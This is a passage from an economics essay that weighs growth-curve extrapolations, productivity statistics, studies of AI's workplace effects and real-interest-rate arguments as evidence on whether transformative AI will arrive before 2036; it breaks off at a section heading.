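Some researchers have fitted curves to very long histories of population and output, and their results point towards an explosion this century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They found that two thousand years of population estimates fitted this formula:

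population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Each doubling here takes about half as long as the one before, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The formula makes population infinite on the date in the title. It gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people.

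The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so a population's growth rate should rise with its size. Kremer found that it did for most of human history. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions, which had started with more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations.

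David Roodman of Open Philanthropy applied the idea to world output in 2020. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures instead of one curve. When he fitted it to output estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, the median date of an explosion was 2047.

Growth since the 1960s is strong evidence against all three as forecasts. World output is now roughly eight times what it was in 1960. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to just the square root of output, it would have nearly tripled. Instead it fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3%, while population growth fell from a peak of around 2% to less than 1%. Kremer's feedback loop stopped working because families chose to have fewer children as they got richer, so higher output no longer produced more people to come up with ideas.

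A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* made the related criticism that Roodman's model treats its shocks as independent of one another, even though periods of fast or slow acceleration tend to persist. The participant expected the relative stagnation of the past forty years or so to continue, and thought this should delay the projection by at least 20 to 40 years. Adding 20 to 40 years to Roodman's median gives a date between 2067 and 2087, close to the date that Nordhaus's corrected straight line would give.

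The curves are still some evidence about a mechanism. If AI systems can do research, higher output can again buy more researchers, in the form of computers, and the loop that broke in the 1960s could restart. The long history suggests that growth accelerates when such a loop is running, but it contains no information about when AI will be good enough to restart it.

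## What do productivity statistics say about AI, and how fast would they respond?

If AI helps people get more done in their current jobs, output per hour should rise, and the United States publishes that figure every three months. In American businesses outside farming, it rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualized rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, which means a rise of about 0.9% in those three months.

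The table compares these figures with earlier periods. The first two averages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, and the next two come from the yearly rates in its *Labor productivity growth*, with a later figure for 2019.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2005 | 3.0 |
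| 2005–2019 | 1.4 |
| Late 2019 to late 2025 | 2.2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Output per hour is growing at about its average rate since 1947, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts at 2.2%. Growth is 1.5 times as fast as it was between 2005 and 2019, but still well below its pace in the boom that came with computers and the internet after 1995. Even that boom was far from an economic singularity.

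Total factor productivity looks weaker. It grew by 0.8% in 2025, after 1.5% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). It grew by an average of 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, above the 0.6% of 2007 to 2019 but below the 1.7% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* gives for 1997 to 2005. Extra equipment, buildings and software per hour worked made the largest contribution to labor productivity growth in 2025, adding 0.9 percentage points.

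Economists at the San Francisco Fed also adjust total factor productivity for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that this adjusted measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. "Flat" is therefore accurate for one series, the one that comes closest to measuring better technology.

Productivity grew slightly faster in Britain than in the United States. The British statistics office, the ONS, estimates that output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but it had just changed how it counts hours. Using the same output figures, output per hour was 8.8% above its 2019 level on the new method and only 3.4% above it on the old one, equivalent to growth of about 1.2% and 0.5% a year.

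Fewer hours can also raise productivity without any firm getting better at what it does. In *The boom in the denominator*, Du gives the example of a weak restaurant or hotel that closes and whose staff move to a stronger one, which raises measured output per job. Something similar may be raising the American figures, since economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to weak hiring and slow growth in hours as well as strong output.

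### Why one quarter says little

The 3.6% is a first estimate, and first estimates of quarterly productivity growth are often far off. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. By late May the figure was 1.6%, according to St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. The bureau then cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). It raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

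The revisions are large because productivity is output divided by hours worked, and both are uncertain. Statisticians estimate them from surveys, tax records and other sources, some of which arrive months later. Annualizing quarterly growth then multiplies any error by about four. If the first estimate of a quarter's output is 0.3% too high, annualized productivity growth comes out 1.2 percentage points too high, which is enough to make ordinary growth look unusually fast.

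Recessions distort the figures for longer. American companies cut staff faster than production, and output per hour rose by 3.6% in 2009 and 3.4% in 2010. Then they rehired, and output per hour did not grow in 2011. Gordon and Sayed (2024) estimate that without this cycle, productivity in private business would have grown by 1.9% a year from 2010 to 2019 instead of 1.1%. If they are right, productivity growth has barely accelerated recently, because much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing recent figures with an artificially weak decade. The pandemic also caused swings, with total factor productivity rising by 3.9% in 2021 and falling by 1.1% in 2022, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.

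Between 2006 and 2019, productivity growth in a given year typically differed from its average by about one percentage point. With that much variation, it would take about four years of data to detect a one-point rise in the underlying trend, if detection means that the new average is two standard errors above the old one. A rise of five points would stand out in the first year, while a rise of 0.1 points would take about four centuries to detect. These estimates treat each year as independent and the old trend as known, so the true waits are probably longer.

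The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a more careful version of this reasoning. Its model sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and calculates the probability that the current period is one of high growth. For the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on labor productivity but 21% based on total factor productivity. Musalem reports a St. Louis Fed estimate of 25% for early 2026.

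The San Francisco economists also ran their model on data ending in 1997. Its results were still uncertain even though the internet boom was already under way, so its present uncertainty is weak evidence. But "high growth" in the model means around 3% a year, as in the late 1990s. Even a high probability of that would be little evidence for or against growth of 30%.

### Looking for AI in the figures

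The timing of recent productivity growth counts against AI as its main cause. Output per hour grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. AI systems improved greatly over those three years and many more companies used them, but output per hour grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and total factor productivity growth fell by almost half.

Many things other than AI could explain the revival in U.S. productivity. BMO's *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) lists heavy business investment, workers moving to more productive industries during and after the pandemic, and a near doubling in applications to start a business.

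Surveys of company executives show mixed results. The largest, *Firm Data on AI* (National Bureau of Economic Research, February 2026), covered almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

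An Atlanta Fed survey of nearly 750 executives, which BMO summarizes, was more favorable. More than half of the firms had invested in AI, and the executives generally reported gains, especially in finance and professional services. However, they perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. Revenue may take time to catch up, but executives who have just paid for AI may also overestimate its benefits.

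Economists at the St. Louis Fed extracted the sentences about productivity from about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls by 5,198 American companies. They then used a language model to classify whether each sentence concerned AI and whether it described the past, the present or the future. By the end of 2025, around 15% of the productivity sentences mentioned AI. About 95% of these AI sentences described gains that were still to come, compared with roughly three quarters of the productivity sentences that did not mention AI. Executives have a strong incentive to tell investors about gains they have already made, so I take their focus on future gains as fairly good evidence that AI had not yet raised productivity much at their companies. The transcripts stop in 2025, though, and AI has changed a lot since.

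Comparisons between kinds of work show stronger signs of an effect from AI. Musalem cites research by St. Louis Fed economists that found productivity had risen in occupations where AI use had become more common. BMO finds that the revival has come almost entirely from services, where most of the office work that AI can help with is done. In manufacturing, output per hour has grown by only 0.4% a year since late 2019. Neither pattern isolates the effect of AI, because the occupations and industries that adopt it first differ from the rest in many other ways, and the movement of workers after the pandemic also favored services.

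Studies of individual workers can isolate AI's effect much better than aggregate statistics can. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by considerably more for the least experienced agents.

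In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with a very different result. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up, METR saw signs of a real speed-up, but many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. This apparent reversal within a year is a reason not to apply any of these results to newer systems. The programmers' mistaken belief also casts doubt on every study that asks people how much time AI saves them.

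Such self-reports are the main way to extend findings from single workplaces to the whole economy. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports on a survey of a representative sample of American workers in late 2024. Workers who used AI estimated that it saved them 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use it, the saving was 1.4%, which the paper converts into a productivity gain of about 1.1%. A gain of that size, spread over two years, would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

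Time saved does not always become output, either. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. The workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but the effect on pay and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Productivity could still have risen if employers kept the gains, but this is a null result from a large sample and good records.

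### Acemoglu's calculation

How much should a 15% gain in a call center matter to an entire economy? Daron Acemoglu worked this out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which produced the best-known low estimate of AI's effect. He relied on a result called Hulten's theorem, which in this case comes down to a single multiplication:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

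A saving matters in proportion to how much people spend on the thing that got cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of an activity that makes up 1% of GDP by a fifth, it frees up resources worth 0.2% of GDP.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by their value. He combined this with a study of computer vision, which found that automation was worth the cost for 23% of the tasks the technology could perform. Multiplying the two, he estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years.

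To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by 40%, and in the other, an early version of the call center study, the gain was 14%. The average is 27%, but this is a saving on labor, which makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so total costs fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 14.4% by 4.6% gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had studied tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

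All of these inputs are based on systems from 2023 or earlier. The workers in both experiments had a chatbot or a tool that suggested replies, neither of which could complete a long programming or research job on its own. The first input and the saving per task are therefore out of date. The 23% is the hardest to judge because it comes from cameras and image recognition, which need costly adaptation to each workplace, and general-purpose language models may need much less.

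If firms found it worthwhile to use AI on all of the 19.9% of tasks, the gain over ten years would be 2.9%. If AI also saved 80% of the labor on those tasks instead of 27%, the gain would be about 8.5%, or a little over 0.8 points a year.

Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result from their own data. According to BMO, they estimated in November 2025 that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth and 1.1 to total factor productivity growth. They used the same theorem as Acemoglu, but took the time savings from actual conversations with Claude, which estimated how long each job would have taken without help. In early 2026 they cut the labor productivity figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks at which the model failed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number. Still, its estimates differ from Acemoglu's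 mostly because the two use different inputs, and as AI improves, those inputs move towards Anthropic's.

The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Private forecasters mostly expect it to add 0.1 to 0.3 points to labor productivity growth. The rough calculation above suggests that national statistics could never confirm the lowest of these estimates, but could confirm or refute Anthropic's within about four years after the gains begin.

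None of these inputs produces transformative AI. Take the most extreme case, in which AI does every task in the economy and labor costs nothing. With labor at a little over half of all costs, the same capital and materials would yield roughly twice as much output. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 8% a year, far short of 30%, and then it stops. (Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, so this stretches it a long way.)

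Explosive growth has to come from things the formula leaves out, such as machines that can build more machines without additional workers, faster research, or products that do not exist yet. Acemoglu considered AI's effects on science but left them out because he thought they were unlikely to be large within ten years. He may well be right, but this is an assumption behind his estimate. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how much AI will add if it only makes existing work cheaper, but it gives no independent reason to think AI will do only that before 2036.

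### Computers, electric motors and unmeasured investment

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. American companies had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth had been slow since 1973. It stayed slow for about eight more years, then roughly doubled. Musalem made the same observation about AI in May 2026.

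In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the historian Paul David argued that the delay was normal, using electricity as his example. The first central power stations in London and New York opened in 1882. By 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

Many of the factories that switched to electricity early gained little. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. The big gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, put up lighter single-story buildings, and shut down one machine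 without stopping the others. But that meant building new factories, and few owners would scrap a good old one. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by around 5% a year.

Daly (2026), who heads the San Francisco Fed, applies the lesson to AI in *The AI Moment?*, arguing that transformations take time and that policymakers should look for early indicators.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe a measurement problem, the productivity J-curve, that adds to the delay. Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of services a year. Ten employees then spend a year cleaning up its records, redesigning its procedures and training their colleagues to use AI instead of doing their usual work. Production falls to $9 million. The work of those ten is worth perhaps $1 million, but the company does not sell it, and statisticians do not record it as an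 investment. Hours are unchanged, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the staff created as much value as before.

The next year, the ten return to their old jobs and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 15%, so the company produces $11.5 million. Measured productivity is 28% higher than in the depressed year, but the true improvement is 15%. The statistics first understate AI's effect and later overstate it, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

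Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure this for earlier technologies, using stock prices to infer how much unrecorded investment came with each dollar that companies spent on software, computers and research. They estimated that by the end of 2017, true total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official level. This large gap had built up over decades.

The J-curve can plausibly hide a percentage point of growth for a few years, but not a growth explosion that has already started. In the example, measured productivity falls in the year when the company *starts* its preparations. If the company kept ten people on such work every year, measured productivity would stay lower but not fall further. So unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. To make true growth of 5% look like 2%, it would have to rise by about 3% of output every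 year. After three years it would reach 9% of output, more than twice what American businesses spend on information-processing equipment and software, and companies could hardly reorganize on that scale without anyone noticing.

### What would count against the lag account

Sceptics reply that a lag can excuse any disappointment, because rising productivity can be read as a sign that AI is working and flat productivity as a sign that the gains are still to come. People could have defended any failed technology this way. The historical examples also suffer from a selection effect, since economists remember electricity and computers, which eventually raised productivity, but not the inventions whose expected gains never arrived. Even the computer boom lasted only about a decade before productivity growth fell back to 1.4%.

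I think this objection succeeds against the general claim that transformations take time, because no productivity data could contradict it. The J-curve is a more specific claim. It says that firms spend heavily on preparations that raise their productivity later, so companies that prepared early should pull ahead of similar companies that waited. Something similar happened with computers. Kevin Stiroh found in 2002 that productivity growth had increased more after 1995 in the industries that had invested most heavily in information technology before then.

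The same comparison can test the lag account for AI. Only 17% of American businesses reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey in December 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so there will be many late adopters to compare with the early ones. (The far higher figure in *Firm Data on AI* comes from a different sample and different questions.) Suppose that by 2030 most businesses use AI, their spending on training and reorganization has leveled off, and the firms that started in 2023 or 2024 are no more productive than similar firms that started in 2028. The preparations would then be complete and no longer lowering measured productivity, so the J-curve could not explain the missing gains. Anyone who still blamed a lag would be returning to the claim that no evidence could contradict. Earnings calls would give quicker but less reliable evidence against the lag account if executives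 kept promising gains year after year and never reported any.

The lag account also poses a problem for people who expect transformative AI before 2036. If AI follows the timetable of electricity, today's productivity figures are very weak evidence of its eventual importance, but most of the gains will arrive after 2036. If AI spreads fast enough to transform the economy within nine years, the lags must be short, and ordinary productivity in 2026 is stronger evidence against such a transformation. The Federal Reserve considers it possible that businesses will adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies of this kind.

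The lag could be long for present systems and short for later ones. People have to redesign procedures around present systems, but they wouldn't have to for a system that could do a whole department's work, including the redesign. If so, productivity figures from 2026 mostly reflect how well companies have absorbed chatbots and early agents, and more capable systems would affect the figures only once they were in use.

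## Why would expecting transformative AI raise real interest rates?

Productivity statistics record what companies have already done, so they cannot reveal an explosion that has yet to begin. Bond prices might, because they depend on what investors expect. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument about interest rates, in January 2023, long-term real rates were very low. The American 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, Chow and colleagues reported, after averaging 0.7% over the year and falling below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. At that rate, £100 lent for the full fifty years comes back with the purchasing power of about £30. (British pension funds buy these bonds to match pensions that rise with prices, so they may accept yields that other lenders would refuse.)

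If people save less when they expect to be much richer or dead, and this pushes real interest rates up, then rates this low meant that investors did not think transformative AI was likely before the bonds matured. Either the investors were right, or anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

This method has an important advantage over Nordhaus's tests. A sudden explosion in growth in 2035 might leave no trace in the national accounts for 2026, but an investor who expected it would still have less reason to buy a ten-year bond today. Chow and colleagues point out that growth can accelerate gradually or all at once, as long as people become much richer before the bond matures.

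### The Ramsey rule

Suppose someone consumes $50,000 worth of goods this year and expects to consume 30% more, or $65,000 worth, next year. An extra dollar will matter less to them next year, because they will already have bought the things they want most. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/consumption^γ, where γ measures how strongly people prefer even consumption over time. With γ = 1, an extra dollar next year is worth 50/65, or 77%, as much as a dollar now. If the person also discounts next year by 1% out of impatience, they will give up a dollar today only in return for about $1.31 next year, which is a real interest rate of 31%.

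To turn this into a general formula, let r be the real interest rate and ρ the rate of impatience. Someone who lends a dollar gives up a dollar's worth of consumption now and gets 1 + r dollars next year. They are indifferent between lending and spending when

value of a dollar now = (1 + r) × value of a dollar next year / (1 + ρ)

This is a simple version of what economists call the Euler equation. If consumption grows at rate g, it becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ, and when the rates are small this is close to

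r = ρ + γg

That is the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and γ at 1 to get their rise from 3% to 31%.

One person who expects a boom can borrow at 3% and spend next year's income early, but not everyone can do this at once, because next year's goods do not exist yet. If everyone tries, the interest rate has to rise until people are content to consume only what is available.

Companies also push rates up when they borrow to invest. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this demand for capital matters as well as the supply of savings, and that borrowing to build data centers is probably raising rates already. If new machines earn 30% a year, few people will lend to the government at 3%. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, modeled this effect in June 2026. In its model, transformative AI raises the return on capital and therefore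 the long-run real rate, unless automation eventually reduces consumer demand so much that the rate falls again.

Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower real interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, quote Fed governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise business investment and reduce household saving. Barr has already raised his estimate of the long-run real rate modestly because of higher productivity. Fed chair Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran argue that AI lowers costs and inflation, so the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy. Their argument is mostly about how a central bank should set short-term rates while supply is growing faster than demand. It does not explain why people who expect to be several times richer in ten years would keep saving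 as much as before.

The predicted rise depends heavily on γ. The table applies the Ramsey rule with ρ at 1%.

| γ | Real rate with 2% growth | Real rate with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |

Economists usually choose a γ between 0.5 and 5, according to Chow and colleagues, though one study of mortgage borrowers implies a γ of 10. That would put the real rate at 21% even with ordinary growth of 2%, so the simple rule cannot be right with a γ that high. But the argument does not depend on a high γ. Even with a γ of 0.2, investors certain of 30% growth would push the real rate to 7%, and none of the real rates that Chow and colleagues examined in 2023 had ever exceeded 5%.

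### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Investors are never certain of future growth, and this uncertainty lowers the real interest rate. Suppose they think growth next year is equally likely to be zero or 30%, for an average of 15%. With γ = 1, the Euler equation gives a real rate of 14%, compared with 16% if they were sure of 15% growth. With γ = 2, the rate is 27%, compared with 34% under certainty.

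Uncertainty about whether the boom will come lowers the real interest rate because a bond pays the same amount either way. That payment is worth much more to people if the boom doesn't come and they haven't become rich, so they value the bond mainly as insurance against that outcome. More uncertainty makes the insurance more valuable, so people save more and lenders accept a lower return.

If growth follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the Ramsey rule becomes

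r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

where g is now average growth measured in logarithms and Var is its variance. In ordinary times the last term hardly matters. If growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points, the variance is 0.0004, and with γ = 1 it lowers the rate by only 0.02 points.

Uncertainty about growth over several decades matters much more, because the possible outcomes move further apart every year. In a model that Andrews and Farboodi set out, the variance term is multiplied by the number of years. If investors are uncertain about average growth over the next thirty years by about two percentage points, the thirty-year real rate is 0.6 points lower with γ = 1 and 2.4 points lower with γ = 2. In the second case, news about AI that created this much uncertainty and also raised expected annual growth by 1.2 points would leave the thirty-year rate unchanged.

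Chow and colleagues show that the basic link holds in several more realistic models, including ones with overlapping generations and ones in which people cannot insure against losing their income. They also note that faster growth would not raise rates if people cared only about how much they consume compared with others, or if new products kept an extra dollar just as valuable to people as they got richer.

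### Extinction and the motive to save

Extinction risk enters the Euler equation in a different place. If humanity has a probability δ of dying out within the year, a loan is worth something to the lender only with probability 1 − δ, so

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one point to the real rate, whatever the value of γ. With growth of 2%, γ = 1 and a 5% risk each year, the real rate is a little over 8%. The risk of a disaster that left survivors would lower the real rate, because the survivors would be poor and would value their bonds highly.

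A high real rate would not show whether investors expected extinction or unlimited abundance. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, both have the same effect on bond prices, because a bond is worthless to its owner in either case.

A lower chance of survival should shift people towards spending, because they enjoy what they spend today whether or not the world ends later. Someone could reason that their savings matter only if humanity survives, and so plan as if it will, but that ignores the enjoyment they would get from spending now even if humanity doesn't survive.

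Most of the evidence that people invest less in the future when they expect shorter lives comes from studies of individuals. A new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, and where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

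These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They do not show how far interest rates would move, because one person's saving has no effect on the market and a college degree is a very different investment from a government bond. They may understate the effect of extinction risk, because a person with a fatal disease can still save for children who will outlive them, and extinction would leave no heirs to save for.

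Evidence about threats to everyone at once is much thinner. Some researchers compared saving with fear of nuclear war during the Cold War, but Chow and colleagues describe the results inconsistently. According to their January 2023 post, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but according to their November 2023 draft, most of the same evidence points the other way. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, unlike extinction. Chow and colleagues searched for studies relating extinction risk to real interest rates and found essentially none, partly because nobody has a reliable measure of how that risk has changed.

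### Does expected growth move real rates in practice?

Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, from 2013 to 2024, in which the relationship between growth and real interest rates was modest or even negative. One of them, by Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, covers long-term real rates going back to 1311.

Chow and colleagues reply that this research measured real rates badly. Inflation-linked bonds are fairly new, so most researchers started from ordinary yields and subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, which they usually calculated from past inflation. In September 2023, American prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, so this method would have forecast inflation of about 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The estimated real rate would have been a full point too low. With γ = 1, that error is at least as large as the effect of a one-point change in expected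 growth.

Old bonds also carried more risk of default. In one long series, real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared that governments would not repay them. Studies of short-term rates have another problem, because central banks slow the economy by raising rates. Higher rates therefore go with slower growth over a year or two, even if faster growth raises rates over ten years.

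To avoid these problems, Chow and colleagues used ten-year inflation-linked bonds from fourteen countries. For a larger sample of up to 89 countries, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected in surveys by Consensus Economics. They adjusted both measures for default risk, then compared them with the same forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years.

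Real rates were higher when expected growth was higher, and they tended to rise when forecasters raised their growth estimates. All sixteen regressions in the 2023 draft gave a positive estimate of γ, ranging from 0.19 to 0.99. The average was 0.53 across the twelve that compared changes in rates with changes in expectations, so when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average.

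But expected growth explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates (R²), and never more than 10% in the regressions that used changes. Chow and colleagues concede that much else must be moving real rates. They attribute the lower estimates of γ in the larger sample to errors in measuring inflation expectations and default risk. Random errors in the measured interest rate would explain the poor fit, but they would not lower the estimates of γ. The estimates may also be lower because growth moves rates less in the emerging economies that this sample adds.

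The regressions also exclude large changes in expected growth, which matter most here. To remove outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which expected ten-year growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. They report that the estimates stay positive with those cases included. Still, the results mostly describe small revisions to ordinary growth forecasts, and the argument requires applying them to a jump of 28 percentage points.

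Whether growth expectations *cause* the higher rates is less clear. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues planned to test this using announcements of important patents, which should raise expected growth without directly affecting interest rates, but they had not finished that section. The abstract of a December 2024 version, reproduced in the blog post *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version more cautiously, as showing that medium-term real rates correlate positively with both expected and actual growth.

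The comparison with actual growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Chow and colleagues plotted real rates at the end of each year against growth over the following ten years for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that high rates tended to come before fast growth. But the American data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they contained only fourteen such periods, nearly all overlapping, which amount to little more than two separate decades. Real rates and growth also both declined in rich countries over this time, and two declining series will look related even if neither affects the other.

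The long historical record has a different weakness. Its best precedent for transformative AI is the Industrial Revolution, which is little guide to what investors would do if they expected growth of 30%. Real rates kept falling through the Industrial Revolution, but growth in income per person rose only from almost zero to between 1% and 2% a year, over several generations. With γ at 0.5, the Ramsey rule predicts that this would raise real rates by less than one percentage point, and a gradual fall in default risk could easily have hidden a rise that small.

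Smaller changes in expected growth are hard to detect in real rates even with modern data. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) divides changes in long-run real rates into expected growth, uncertainty and "pure discounting", which covers everything else. Another version of the paper, *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, attributes 35% of the decline in American rates to pure discounting. Since 2020, estimates of the long-run American real rate have risen by about one percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle because they could not explain it with news about government deficits, AI or monetary policy. With γ at 0.5, a rise of that size could reflect a two-point increase in expected growth or something unrelated to growth.

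Halperin accepted this limit in his Mercatus Center interview, saying that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates. With γ at 0.53, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% would add 1.6 percentage points to the real rate. Long-term rates had already risen about twice that much since the depths of the pandemic, a rise he attributed mostly to monetary policy. If investors were sure that growth would instead rise to 30%, the real rate would increase by about 15 points.

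## Can real interest rates tell a ten percent chance from a much smaller one?

Few investors can be sure that growth will reach 30%, but they might give it a modest chance. A 10% chance would raise the real yield on a ten-year bond by less than 0.75 percentage points, which is less than half of the 1.5 points found by taking a tenth of the 15-point rise under certainty. Ordinary movements in real rates are often larger than this effect.

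### Simulations for thirty-year bonds

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues estimated the effect with a version of the Euler equation that allows for uncertainty. In their model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, humanity has a 15% chance of dying out, and otherwise growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate is 2.8% if transformative AI has no chance of arriving.

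The main simulation uses yearly probabilities from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% after that. Together these give a 45% chance by 2043 and raise the thirty-year real rate to 5.9%. Other simulations use lower and higher probabilities. The middle column of the table is calculated from the yearly probabilities in each simulation.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Implied chance before 2036 | Rise in the 30-year real rate (points) |
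|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | about 6% | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | about 11% | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 28% | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | about 59% | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | about 84% | 13.0 |

The last two rows are very hard to reconcile with the bond market. The thirty-year real rate was 1.6% at the time, and another 6.5 points would have taken it to about 8%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, meaning that they gave it a very low probability. But their evidence was two simulations that start from a 50% chance. A 10% chance of transformative AI before 2036 is much closer to the second row, where the rate rises by 1.1 points.

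Even those 1.1 points mostly reflect the chance of transformative AI after 2036. In that simulation, the chance over all thirty years is about 31%. If investors gave it a 10% chance before 2036 and no chance afterwards, the thirty-year rate would rise by at most 0.35 points. If they gave it no chance before 2036 but a high chance in the 2040s, the rate would rise a lot. The thirty-year rate is therefore a poor guide to what investors think about the next nine years.

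The predicted rise in real interest rates also depends on the chance of stagnation. When Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance that growth would stop altogether by 2053, the rise in their main simulation shrank from about 3 percentage points to 2.1, because bonds are valuable insurance against that outcome. The split between good and bad AI outcomes hardly matters, since going from no risk of extinction to certain extinction once transformative AI arrives raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

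### The most that a ten percent chance can add

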